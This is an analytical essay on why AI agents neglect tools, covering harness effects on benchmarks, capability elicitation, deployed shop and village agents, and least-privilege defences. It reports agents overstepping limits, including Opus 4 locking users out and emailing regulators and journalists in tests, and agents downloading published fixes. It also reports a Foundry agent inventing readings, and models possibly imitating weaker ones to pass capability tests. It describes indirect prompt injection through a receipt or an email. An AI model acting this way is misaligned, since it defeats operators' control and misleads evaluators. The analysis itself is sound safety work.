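With the second description, the researchers no longer detected any more sensitivity to wording than when the model answered without tools. With the third, most of the extra sensitivity remained. A tester who started with the second description would have reported a stable benchmark and a capable Phi-4, even though the model and the programs had not changed.

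Moving the description into the system prompt, without changing its text, raised Qwen3-8B's call rate on molecules to 100% under every wording. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same move widened the gap between wordings from 22 points to 52. An operator can't tell what effect a change like this will have without testing it on the model in question.

In these tests, the models called a tool by writing a line of plain text. Most commercial agents use the structured format their model learned in training. When the researchers switched Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B to their own structured formats, all three called a tool on every molecule question. So the 17-point spread is probably larger than a tester with a modern harness would see for a simple tool that answers the question outright. But even with structured formats, Mistral-Small-24B's call rate on financial tables ranged from 28% to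 90% depending on the wording, a bigger gap than with plain text, and Qwen3-8B's call rate in mathematics ranged from 24% to 84%.

Two further checks support the explanation that missed calls caused the instability. Giving two of the models four times as much room to write left their call rates as uneven as before, so a lack of space wasn't the cause. The researchers also replaced some of the tools' reports with wrong answers. The models kept calling at the same rates, but the extra sensitivity disappeared as the share of wrong reports rose to 50%. This follows from the identity, because when a call no longer improves the answer, a₁ − a₀ shrinks towards zero and the call rate stops mattering.

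The call rate explains much less when a tool supplies only part of the answer. For tables and mathematics, the tools returned a row of figures or the result of one calculation, and the model had to do the rest. On these tasks, changes in call rate accounted for less than a tenth of the variation between wordings, compared with 94% for molecules. Most models also scored lower with these tools than without them. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 55% to 22% on tables, where 61% of its runs ended because it had used up its six calls. A low score with tools can therefore mean that the model called them too rarely, too often or badly, and a tester needs the call records to find out which.

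### How far the harness can move a score

A tool's description is one part of a harness, and the other parts can also make a model seem less capable than it is. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, in a simple harness and 62.2% in the best public harness for that model. The better harnesses often contained prompts written for that benchmark, such as separate instructions for finding the bug and for writing tests.

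*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is a more controlled comparison, with hypotheses registered in advance. The GAIA benchmark tests general assistants on questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Five models answered 139 questions three times in each of three harnesses. The first, *ReAct*, is a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The second splits the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that checks the answer. In the third, the model writes a plan without tools and then carries it out in a fresh prompt.

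On the harder of the two levels, the models scored as follows. A software error on Anthropic's side cut short some of the Claude runs, and the figures in brackets leave those runs out:

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 70% (84%) | 66% (82%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 62% (74%) | 60% (71%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 43% (51%) | 22% (24%) |
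| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

The largest gap is for Opus, at 28 points (56% versus 84%) when the broken runs are left out. Counting them as failures halves the gap to 14 points. If all 43 broken runs in the second harness had succeeded, it would be 31 points. The error tended to occur after the harness had trimmed a long history, so the broken runs may have been on harder questions than average. In that case, 28 points is somewhat too high.

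ReAct also had different tools from the other two harnesses. It had a web browser that the model had to steer page by page, while the others had a web search tool and a text editor. The 28-point gap therefore reflects both a different loop and different tools. Between the other two harnesses, whose tools were identical, Opus's scores differ by only 1 to 4 points, but Haiku scores 20 to 26 points higher with the rater, and Gemini scores 11 points higher with planning first. The structure of the loop evidently can matter a lot, but for Opus most of the gap could have come from the tools.

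Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. The prediction held for the three Claude models on the easier questions, once the broken runs were left out. But on the harder questions, Opus depended on the harness at least as much as Haiku did, so a tester can't assume that the problem will fade as models improve.

The number of tool calls was a poor guide to success here. On the harder questions, the models averaged 22 calls per attempt with ReAct, 9 with the rater and 6 when they planned first, but most of them scored lowest with ReAct.

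A harness can also affect results by changing what the model can still see. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two versions of one harness, with the model limited to about 20,000 tokens of text at once. One version kept the full conversation in order. The other shortened old tool results as space ran out and stepped in when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The same model completely solved 43 of 169 software tasks with the first version and 72 with the second. A tester who used only the first version would have attributed the lower score to the model losing track.

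### Comparisons that find small effects

Several careful studies find that the harness matters much less than this. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, point out that most comparisons run each model once in each harness, even though an agent's score changes from run to run. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, then reran the same combinations with nothing changed. On 45 hard software tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks in a typical comparison, the same share as rerunning with the same harness.

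On a larger set of about 445 tasks, twelve comparisons were made between two harnesses running the same model. In eight of them, the difference was small enough to rule out a true gap of more than 5 points. Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 93% and 95% of the tasks it completed in every harness. Averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, although mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a shell, while Claude Code adds special tools for files and searching and a long system prompt.

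There were exceptions in both directions. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because the model's replies hit a length limit and OpenCode didn't let it continue. But OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

Access that a tester forgets about can inflate a score as well as lower it. Liu and Han had to discard some early runs because the agents had web access and, in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts, downloaded the published fix from GitHub.

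*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) also starts from a fairly modest gap, in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another on a set of command-line tasks. Its own test of three harnesses and two models found differences of 0 to 8 points in tasks solved and up to 40-fold in the text processed per solved task. An average can also hide opposite effects. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) found no clear overall winner between Anthropic's own harness and a neutral one for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's was 9 points worse on tasks in existing projects and about 24 points better on programming-contest problems, though the test included only 19 contest problems.

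METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, roughly how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Critics suspected that METR's simple harnesses held the models back, so *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares those harnesses with the commercial ones. When METR resampled its results thousands of times, Claude Code beat METR's own harness for Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat METR's harness for GPT-5 in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

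The commercial harnesses are built for work with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do one more thing, although there was no user to reply. METR thinks small changes to the prompts might have helped moderately. When it quadrupled the amount of text that Opus 4.5 could process in Claude Code, the estimate barely changed. The result doesn't carry over to every benchmark, even for the same model. On CORE-Bench, where agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers, Opus 4.5 nearly doubled its accuracy when the testers moved it from their own harness to Claude Code.

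Measurements of safety show a similar pattern. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) ran six models through about 60,000 tests of bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear). Two of the three harnesses changed the overall score by less than 2 points compared with asking the model directly. Changing the same questions from multiple choice to open answers moved scores by about 5 to 20 points, partly because the two formats must be scored differently.

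The third harness lowered the overall score by 7.3 points. It broke each question into parts for separate copies of the model to answer, and usually dropped the multiple-choice options. The copies then answered as if the question were open-ended, and another call to the model had to fit their answers to the options. Here, too, the harness failed to pass on something the model needed. The effect varied widely between models. On sycophancy, Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse in this harness and Llama 4 did 18.8 points better. These tests contain little that a tool could help with, so they are weak evidence about tools either way.

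I expect scores to differ little between harnesses when each gives the model a workable way to reach the answer, which for coding tasks mostly means a shell. Scores differ a lot when one harness keeps the model from the answer with a clumsy browser, a cut-off reply or a missing list of options.

Agreement between harnesses is also limited evidence. It shows that the harnesses are about equally good, but they may all have the same gap. If none of three harnesses mentions the refund tool, all three will produce the same low score, and their agreement will make that score look trustworthy.

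### Using more of a resource and using it well

An agent can leave a resource unused by failing to call a tool or by stopping early. In an experiment from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a prompt for producing poems that would please a hidden judge. It could send batches of poems to the judge, up to a fixed budget, and had to infer the judge's taste from the scores. The agent used a smaller share of its budget when the budget was larger.

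The experimenters distinguished how much of the budget the agent used from how much it improved with each score it obtained. Different changes affected each quantity. Telling the agent that it could learn the judge's taste, and that near-perfect results were possible, made it improve more per score but didn't make it request more scores. With GPT-5.5 in place of Opus, that message alone raised the final result from 0.133 to 0.412 on the experimenters' scale.

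To make the agent spend more, they replaced it with a fresh copy each time it tried to finish. The new copy received a summary and all the earlier files. This and the encouraging prompt together roughly doubled the final result at every budget.

Simply demanding more effort worked badly. When the agent had to use 95% of its budget before it could finish, it used up the rest generating large batches of poems from prompts it had already tried. When the harness returned an instruction to work harder after every submission, the agent claimed in 13 of 15 runs that it had run out of useful ideas, with more than half of the budget left on average.

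These results come from one kind of task with five hidden judges, so the doubling may not apply elsewhere. But the split also applies to tools. A tester who forces an agent to call a tool raises c, but the score rises only if the extra calls are good.

### What a failed test supports

Suppose the shop tests its agent, under its current instructions, on 300 complaints about broken goods, and the agent never issues a refund. If real complaints resemble the test ones, the shop can be 95% confident that the agent will issue refunds for fewer than about 1% of them. This bound is sound for the agent's present behaviour, but it stops applying when somebody adds a line about refunds to the system prompt.

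To claim that the model *cannot* issue refunds, evaluators must show that it would fail with any combination of instructions, tools and training that it might reasonably receive. A failed test can't show this by itself, because the model might have succeeded with better elicitation.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) shows that a model able to distinguish everything its evaluator can distinguish could, in principle, imitate a weaker model exactly. No test of its behaviour would reveal the difference, however good the elicitation. Anyone who argues that a model is safe only because it failed capability tests must therefore assume that it was cooperating. The proof applies to idealised agents and doesn't show that any real model imitates a weaker one.

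*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, is more hopeful. It defines a capability evaluation as one that gives an upper bound on risk, but only for particular models in a particular deployment. The tester chooses a measure of harm, builds a test task that resembles the harmful one, elicits the best possible performance and extrapolates to the deployment. For the shop, the harm might be the money refunded each month to people who aren't owed it, and the test task might be a set of fraudulent complaints.

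One of the two dangers elicitation has to cover is that people will get more out of the model than the testers did. To put an upper limit on what those people could get, the testers need a team at least as skilled and persistent as the people it stands in for. The shop's team would have to try messages that name the refund tool, since a customer can mention it even though the operator didn't. Redwood Research thinks such a comparison is feasible for lone attackers, but not for a model that anyone can download, because no team can stand in for the whole research community.

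The other danger is that something in the deployment will bring out behaviour that never appeared in the test. Redwood Research gives two arguments for ruling this out. The first relies on prompting a *helpful-only* model, a version trained to go along with every request. The tester lists reasons the model might underperform, argues that this training has removed most of them, and argues separately that the rest are unlikely. The training can remove a habit only if the habit shows up during training.

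A general reluctance to call tools would probably show up there if the training included tools, but a failure to connect cracked kettles with `issue_refund` wouldn't, because only the shop has that tool. The argument works for that failure only if the tester's prompts explain the tool.

The second argument relies on training the model for the task. It holds only if the model underperforms on the training tasks in the same way as on the test, the training penalises it for doing so, and the penalty removes the behaviour. The second condition can fail when a model neglects a tool, as it did when the model that Hu and colleagues trained learned to avoid tools it used badly. Rewarding correct answers penalises a missed call only if the call would have helped the model at that point in training, so a model that needs practice with a tool before it benefits may never get that practice.

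Redwood Research lists other ways the argument could fail. The training tasks may be too few, or human graders may not recognise performance better than their own. The model's best strategy may also be one that people wouldn't think to demonstrate. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents called the scoring program about eight times as often as the human experts did. Training the agents to copy the experts could have taught them to use that tool less.

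The most direct way to check an elicitation method is to hide a known ability and see whether the method recovers it. Researchers have done this with models trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. The test is simpler with tools, because a tester can measure the agent's performance with a full description of the tool, remove the description, and see how much of the performance the method restores. Success would support using the method on similar tools, but it couldn't rule out an ability that no prompt has yet brought out, such as a use of the shell that none of the testers thought of.

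## What has been seen in agents at work?

In spring 2025, an AI agent that ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. It used its web search tool well to find suppliers, but it quoted prices for the cubes without doing any research.

When an agent at work leaves a tool unused, the cause is harder to identify than in an experiment. The agent's instructions may have left the tool out, the agent may have lacked permission to use it, or the model may have chosen to do something else. In a running business, nobody changes one of these while holding the others fixed, so an observer has to infer the cause from logs, configuration files and what happened after someone stepped in.

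### The shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic ran the shop with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, managed the business for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, talk to customers over Slack and change prices at the checkout. It could also email wholesalers and the people who restocked the fridge, though Andon Labs acted as both.

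Anthropic published an excerpt of the system prompt. It told Claudius to make a profit by stocking popular products, and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It also covered details such as storage space and the hourly fee for physical labour. The excerpt had no instruction to look up an item's cost before quoting a price, though the rest of the prompt may have had one.

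Claudius neglected its pricing tool too. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. When a customer pointed out that it was charging $3 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could get it free, it did not change the price.

Claudius had already used both tools successfully, so permission wasn't the problem. Anthropic thinks many of the mistakes happened because Claudius needed more scaffolding, meaning more careful prompts and business tools that are easier to use. An omitted instruction could well explain the cube prices, but it explains the Coke Zero less well, since the customer had more or less supplied the missing hint. Claudius also announced a plan to get rid of discount codes and was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that Claudius's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to give customers what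 they asked for, so the model's own tendencies probably contributed too.

A second post, Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), covers a later period in which the shop mostly stopped losing money. By then a great deal had changed:

| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5 |
| Research tools | Web search | Better web search and a browser for checking prices and delivery times |
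| What the agent had paid for its stock | Not always visible | Always visible in the inventory system |
| Customer records | The agent's own notes | Customer management software |
| Requests for new products | Claudius often quoted a price straight away | Instructions to check the price and delivery time first |
| Other agents | None | A "CEO" and an agent for custom merchandise |
| Sites | San Francisco | San Francisco, New York and London |

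Anthropic says one of the most effective changes in Project Vend was instructing the agent, Claudius, to check prices and delivery times with its research tools. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waits, which were more realistic. This is the project's closest example of an agent neglecting a tool until its instructions said when to use it.

But the research tools had also improved, which Anthropic says helped a lot, and the model was newer. Anthropic doesn't report testing the old model with the new instructions, or the new model with the old ones, so we can't tell how much each change helped. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal later tried the set-ups from both phases, but that only compares them as a whole.

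Other things changed that had little to do with Claudius's tools. Employees grew tired of pressing it for discounts. The CEO agent cut discounts by about 80%, but it also tripled refunds and approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied it. Anthropic suspects the business may have made money in spite of its CEO. The metal cubes don't offer a clean comparison either, because some types became profitable in phase two with help from a laser etching machine that Andon Labs had bought to engrave them in-house.

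After the inventory system was changed to always show the purchase price, Claudius no longer had to decide to look it up. Vercel got a similar benefit by putting its documentation index in the prompt. A later drop in loss-making sales could therefore come from the price being visible, even if the agent was no more willing to use tools.

### A shared history that agents have to search

AI Village is a public experiment that has run every weekday since April 2025. The research group AI Digest runs it and gives agents from several developers a computer each, internet access, email accounts and a group chat. The agents get a new goal roughly every week, such as raising money for charity or organising an event.

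Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that each agent's prompt contains the organisers' description of its situation and tools, the agent's own memory and the most recent events. After about 40 actions, the agent writes down whatever it wants to keep and starts a new session with the updated memory. If the memory gets too long, the agent has to rewrite it in fewer words.

An agent that edits its own memory writes part of its own instructions, and it can leave a tool out of them. Binksmith says that an agent sometimes drops its Twitter account from its memory and never tweets again, even though the account still works and the agent still has a browser.

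Agents can recover lost information with a tool that searches the Village's history. They ask a question about a range of dates, and another model reads the full chat transcript for that period and answers. Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, reports in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the agents still weren't relying on the searchable record to remember things in practice. They wrote onboarding guides but didn't point newcomers to them, and they wrote up lessons that they later learned again.

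Kozobarich gives no count of searches, and at least one agent used the tool heavily. During a 2026 fundraiser, GPT-5.4 monitored the Village by repeatedly searching its history. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) describes this as a new type of busywork. A count of calls would have made the search tool look popular that week.

A lack of permission can't explain why the agents neglect to search, and the organisers do describe the agents' tools to them. The problem seems to be that an agent must notice it has forgotten something before it has a reason to search. An agent with no memory of its Twitter account, for example, won't look for it. The neglect is therefore partly the model's choice, but the model lacks the information that would make a search worthwhile.

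Reminders that agents write for themselves can also fail. On 25 May 2026, the organisers gave the agents a day to improve their memories and warned that they would have to remember to use any external store they built. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) describes what followed, in a summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that may contain errors. Claude Opus 4.7 had sent other agents duplicate feedback even though its memory contained a rule to check for its own earlier message. It concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves". GPT-5.5 then wrote a script to block duplicates by requiring a short note before each message. But the agents couldn't change their harness, so the script helps only if an agent remembers to run it.

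The organisers have sometimes been at fault as well. Binksmith writes that they occasionally step in when agents are confused because the system prompt doesn't explain how something works, but doesn't name the tools involved. The clearest example of a prompt change involves a tool that locates buttons and links on the screen. All the agents get the same tool descriptions, but Gemini agents kept making mistakes, so the organisers added a reminder to call this tool before every click. Other models evidently managed without it, which suggests that the Gemini models' habits at least partly caused the mistakes. Binksmith doesn't say how much the reminder helped.

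Two other agents had trouble with tools for reasons other than a missing mention. According to Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, the organisers retired Grok 4 because it couldn't work out the format for calling tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept misclicking and wrongly recorded the failures in its memory as software errors, and it then expected the next misclick to be a bug too.

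Tekofsky calls the Village's events existence proofs and warns against treating them as controlled measurements. Each model has only one copy with one accumulated memory, so a fresh copy of Gemini might never have reached the same conclusion. The organisers checked for under-elicitation by running a second Claude Opus 4.5 in a harness based on Claude Code, and over four months they noticed no major difference between the two copies. That is mild evidence that the Village's harness isn't severely limiting its agents, although both copies might neglect the same things.

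### Instructions for tools that the agent can't use

An agent can also have the right instructions but lack permission to use a tool. Saxton (2026), in *My agents weren't allowed to use the tool I was testing*, describes a two-week trial of a new search tool in a multi-agent system at home. The plan was to record a set of searches on the first day, repeat them on the fourteenth and compare the results.

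Every agent's file named the new tool. The instructions told the agents to prefer it and to fall back on the old search tool if they had to. Saxton also sent the new service a question directly and got a correct answer.

On the first day, Saxton ran one job the way it normally runs, on a schedule and with only a scheduled job's permissions. The agent requested the new tool and the harness refused. Saxton had built several tools together and added the others to the allowed list, but had forgotten this one, which came last. The old search tool had been on the list all along. The direct question had worked because it didn't pass through the permission system.

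Without that test run, every agent would have requested the new tool, been refused, and used the old one as instructed. The results would have looked fine, and the only sign of the problem would have been one line in each transcript. After two weeks, Saxton would have compared the old tool with itself and found that the results matched perfectly.

Saxton added one line to the permissions and ran the same job again. This time the results came from the new tool. Because nothing else had changed, the cause is much clearer than in Project Vend. The instructions were correct and the model followed them. The only fault was a missing permission, which a sensible fallback would have hidden.

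The code editor Zed had the opposite fault. Its permissions worked as intended, but its instructions were wrong. Users can choose a profile that limits which tools the agent gets. *Only include tool guidance in system prompt when profile has tools enabled*, by Durán Carvajal and Fenner, explains that Zed presented all the tools to the model in the first message, even under the restricted "Minimal" profile. The model then tended to try to call tools it didn't have, and the calls failed. A user could reproduce the problem by asking the agent to write to a file.

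The changed code shows that this happened because Zed built the system prompt from all of the conversation's tools instead of only those the profile allowed. The fix, made in October 2025, builds the prompt from the tools enabled for the current turn. A new automated test checks that the system prompt has no section on using tools when the agent has none.

Zed's prompt had created what Gaver calls a false affordance. The model's attempts were reasonable given the text it received, so it would be unfair to count the failed calls against it.

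### Agents that ignore explicit instructions

Missing instructions are not the only cause of unused tools, since adding the instructions does not always fix the problem. Humbert-Droz's clinical agent checked laboratory values more reliably once its prompt made the tool mandatory, but other operators have tried the same remedy with less success.

In a forum post titled *How can I ensure my AI agent will always use a tool?*, a user of the automation platform n8n describes an agent that occasionally skips its search tool and answers from memory, with no error message, although its prompt tells it to always search. The agent ran on GPT-4o, and GPT-4.1 had seemed to ignore the instruction more often. In *How to get AI Agent to follow system prompt*, another n8n user describes an agent that mostly didn't call its tools, even though the user had given it a list explaining each tool and told it to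 justify using or not using each one.

Carter, in *Force Agent to use a tool*, reports a similar problem on Retool, a platform for building business software. An agent was supposed to deliver its results through a particular tool but sometimes didn't, even after Carter changed the prompt to require it. Carter asked for a setting that would make a tool compulsory.

In all three reports the agent sometimes called the tools, so a missing permission is unlikely to be the cause. The instructions also mentioned the tools, which leaves the model's own choice, perhaps influenced by something else in the prompt. The reports can't show how common the problem is, because people whose agents follow instructions have no reason to ask for help.

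*Foundry Agent Refusing to Use Tools* (Abanes, 2026) describes a similar problem that probably has a different cause. An agent on Microsoft's Foundry platform had stopped using its tools, even though its instructions told it to rely only on tools and to alert the user if it couldn't. It ignored direct orders to consult a knowledge base, invented readings, and, when Abanes objected, promised to use the tools next time.

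Abanes posted the part of the agent's log where the platform requests a list of tools from a connected service. The service had returned an empty list, yet the log recorded the step's status as "OK". If the other connections failed in the same way, the model had no tools to call. An AI-generated reply on the forum suggested bad credentials or a faulty tool definition, but nobody had confirmed the cause. The model was still at fault for making up readings, but it probably seemed to refuse to use tools because none had been declared to it, and rewriting the instructions would not have fixed that.

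### Three tools in one installation

In *The Install and Hope Problem with MCP Tools*, Shimo found several causes of tools going unused in a single copy of Claude Code. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Shimo had installed three MCP tools correctly and then checked how often the agent used them.

The first, `mgrep`, was a search tool meant to replace the one built into Claude Code. The harness added instructions to every session that made using `mgrep` mandatory and forbade the built-in search. The agent never called it in more than two weeks. Shimo blames the way Claude Code handled MCP tools. The prompt listed only their names, so the model had to load a tool's definition before calling it, whereas the built-in search was ready at once.

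That explanation is plausible, but the built-in tool could also do the job, and Claude's training has given it practice with Anthropic's own common tools. Shimo doesn't report a trial with the definition of `mgrep` loaded from the start, which would help separate the effect of the extra step from that of habit.

The second tool, `claude-mem`, saved 1,492 notes about past sessions in two weeks. It put an index of their titles into the prompt at the start of each session. The model had no instructions on when to look up the notes themselves, and it never looked them up. Shimo points out that a person can't easily ask the agent to search for something they have both forgotten. AI Village's history search has the same weakness.

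The agent had called the third tool, which helped it reason in steps, 48 times. After Claude Code gained a built-in feature for extended reasoning, calls fell to zero over the next ten days because the agent no longer needed the tool. Shimo eventually removed all three tools and noticed no loss.

*How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash*, a 2026 post, reports that coding agents also now often use Bash, a common shell, instead of the dedicated tools their harness provides for reading, editing and searching files. It also reports that an agent left with only Bash and a media viewer completed about as many tasks as it had with all its tools. Preferring the shell may therefore be a good choice, at least for programming.

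### How often does this happen?

Nobody has published a good estimate of how often deployed agents leave useful tools unused. The largest studies measure something else.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses 998,481 tool calls sampled at random from traffic on the company's developer interface. The sample can't include tools that nobody called, and it gives extra weight to agents that make many calls. Anthropic could in principle compare the calls with the tools each customer declares, but it says it can't reliably link a customer's separate requests into sessions. It would therefore struggle to tell whether an agent used a tool later in the same job.

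The study offers some evidence about missing permissions. In Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions, when the agent stopped on its own, it did so 12% of the time to request missing credentials or access. Claude itself classified the reasons, using a sample of 500,000 completed turns. These agents had noticed the gap and asked for help. An agent like Saxton's, which had a permitted fallback, would have kept working and so wouldn't be counted in the 12%.

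Anthropic also finds a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. Part of its evidence is that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code nearly doubled over about three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Cautious users and unambitious tasks could also contribute to the overhang, so the finding doesn't show how many tools go unused.

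In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) catalogued 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers, which are programs that give agents access to tools. Download figures were available for 3,854 of the servers. Tools that change something, such as those that edit files or send payments, made up 36% of all the tools but about 65% of use as measured by downloads.

A download shows that a server was installed, but Stein didn't observe whether agents then called its tools. The servers with download figures offer about 11 tools each on average, so a developer who wants one tool may install ten others. The figures also omit many remotely hosted tools and connectors built into chatbots. Stein defines an agent's action space by its tools, which is reasonable for studying what agents could do, but the effective action space may be much smaller.

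Companies could measure their own agents' tool use, but according to tianpan.co's *The Dead Tool Nobody Can Remove From the Registry* (2026), most teams can't say how often each agent called a given tool in the last ninety days. This is a practitioner's impression and isn't based on a survey.

Better counts of tool calls alone wouldn't show how often agents neglect a tool. If a shop's agent issues no refunds for a week, it may have neglected the refund tool, or no customer may have been due a refund. To estimate the rate of neglect, someone would have to judge which of that week's conversations warranted a refund and check in how many of those the agent used the tool.

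## Does leaving a tool out of the instructions restrain an agent?

Some of the evidence suggests that a shop owner could keep an agent from handing out refunds by leaving them out of the system prompt. In the ETH Zurich study, agents almost never ran uv unless a context file mentioned it, and agents lacking environmental curiosity often ignored solutions they had already seen. If agents rarely use tools they haven't been told about, leaving a tool unmentioned looks like an easy safety measure that needs no change to the software.

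Leaving a tool out of the instructions probably does reduce accidental use. But those experiments measured what agents did on particular tasks under particular instructions. The owner also needs to know what the agent will do next month, when the tasks and instructions may be different. The agent will still have access to refunds then, whatever leads the model to use it.

### What can bring the tool back into use

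An agent whose instructions leave out `issue_refund` still has permission to call it, and several events could lead it to do so. Someone may edit the system prompt, perhaps adding a line about doing whatever it takes to keep customers happy. The operator may switch to a newer model that calls tools more readily. A customer may ask for `issue_refund` by name after learning of it from a forum or the agent itself. Or the agent may read text that someone wrote to manipulate it, such as an instruction buried in a receipt attached to a complaint. Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection*.

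A little arithmetic shows why they matter. Let q be the share of conversations in which something brings the refund tool up, p₁ the chance of a refund call in those conversations, and p₀ the chance in all the others. Then

P(refund call) = (1 − q)·p₀ + q·p₁.

Suppose, with invented figures, that p₀ is one in 10,000, p₁ is 50% and q is 1%. The agent will make about 51 refund calls in 10,000 conversations, and 50 of them will come from the 1% in which something brought the tool up. If the owner tests the agent on 300 ordinary complaints, the owner has a 97% chance of seeing no refunds, because the test measures only p₀.

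The value of q also changes, because a fraudster who finds a message that works can send it in every conversation and share it with others. If the shop removes the agent's access to refunds, p₀ and p₁ both fall to zero, as long as the agent has no other route to the payment system.

### Removing the access

Computer security has an old rule for such cases, called *least privilege*, under which a program should have only the access its job requires. Google's Android Developers guide *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* makes this rule its main remedy for AI models that can act on other systems.

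OWASP, a non-profit foundation, publishes lists of common security weaknesses, including a top ten for applications built on language models. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes the weakness that lets a system take damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever the cause. The system may have *excessive functionality*, meaning tools it doesn't need. It may have *excessive permissions*, as when a tool that should only read a database can also delete records. Or it may have *excessive autonomy*, meaning it can take high-impact actions without anyone's approval. Excessive agency was sixth on the 2025 list and is third on the 2026 list, for which OWASP (2026) drew on thousands of real security incidents.

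In one of OWASP's examples of excessive functionality, developers try a plugin, drop it for a better one, and leave the old one available to the agent. The old plugin is very close to an unmentioned tool, because the developers have no reason to mention it in the instructions and may well forget it is there.

In another example, a personal assistant has access to a mailbox so that it can summarise incoming email, but the plugin its developer chose can also send messages. An attacker sends the user an email that tricks the assistant into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it. The attack could work even if the assistant's instructions never mentioned sending email, which its job doesn't require.

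OWASP suggests a plugin that can only read mail, a login that permits only reading, or a person who reviews each message and presses "send". All of these work whatever the model outputs. OWASP also advises developers to let the receiving system, not the model, decide whether an action is allowed. Logging and limits on how fast an agent can act are useful too, but OWASP classes them as ways to limit damage rather than prevent it.

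The shop could restrict refunds at several points, and each restriction can fail in its own way:

| What the shop does | What could still lead to a refund |
|---|---|
| Leaves refunds out of the system prompt | A new prompt or model, a customer's message, or text that the agent reads |
| Stops declaring `issue_refund` | A shell or other general tool that can reach the payment system |
| Revokes the agent's payment credential | Another credential that the agent can find |
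| Requires a person to approve each refund | A person who approves requests without checking them |

General tools are the hardest to handle. OWASP recommends avoiding open-ended tools such as a shell where possible and giving the agent a narrower one instead, for example one that can only write files. A support agent can probably do without a shell, but losing it would limit a coding agent much more, since it can do most of its work with a shell alone.

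### The same tools with bolder instructions

An instruction can change what an agent does with a tool without naming the tool. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which reports on tests done before their release, describes scenarios in which Opus 4 had a command line and came across serious wrongdoing by its users. When the system prompt also contained a phrase such as "take initiative" or "act boldly", the model frequently took drastic steps, locking users out of systems and sending mass emails to journalists and law enforcement.

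In one test, Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a simulated drug company and found a plan to hide 55 serious adverse events from the US Food and Drug Administration. A simulated user asked it a simple, loosely related question. Before the user could intervene, the model emailed a summary of the fraud to regulators and a news outlet. Its system prompt had told it to act boldly in service of its values and to follow its conscience even when that conflicted with routine procedures. The part of the prompt that Anthropic quotes doesn't mention email or regulators.

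An operator could easily write a line like that to make an agent more helpful, without thinking about its email tool. Anthropic considers such whistleblowing perhaps appropriate in principle, but warns that an agent could act wrongly if its information is incomplete or misleading. It advises caution with instructions that invite agents to take initiative in ethically questionable settings.

Anthropic doesn't report how often Opus 4 took these steps in the same scenario with and without the bold wording, so the size of the effect is unknown. The model also took similar but milder actions under subtler prompts. In a separate statement, Anthropic says the behaviour had appeared only in tests that combined broad access to tools with instructions stressing initiative. This suggests that the instructions matter, but the tests differed from ordinary use in both tool access and instructions.

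The system card does give counts for a broader category, surprising high-impact actions that weren't directly prompted. A classifier found 58 cases in 414 test conversations with Opus 4, or 14%. It found 45 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 42 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 36 for Claude Sonnet 4. These aren't rates for ordinary use, because another model ran the conversations and tried to provoke bad behaviour. It could write the tested model's system prompt and give it fictional tools. The gap between Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.7 could also be due to chance, although Anthropic says Opus 4 often went to greater extremes. Sonnet 4 came out alongside Opus 4 but had the fewest cases, so an operator can't assume that a newer model will take either more or less initiative.

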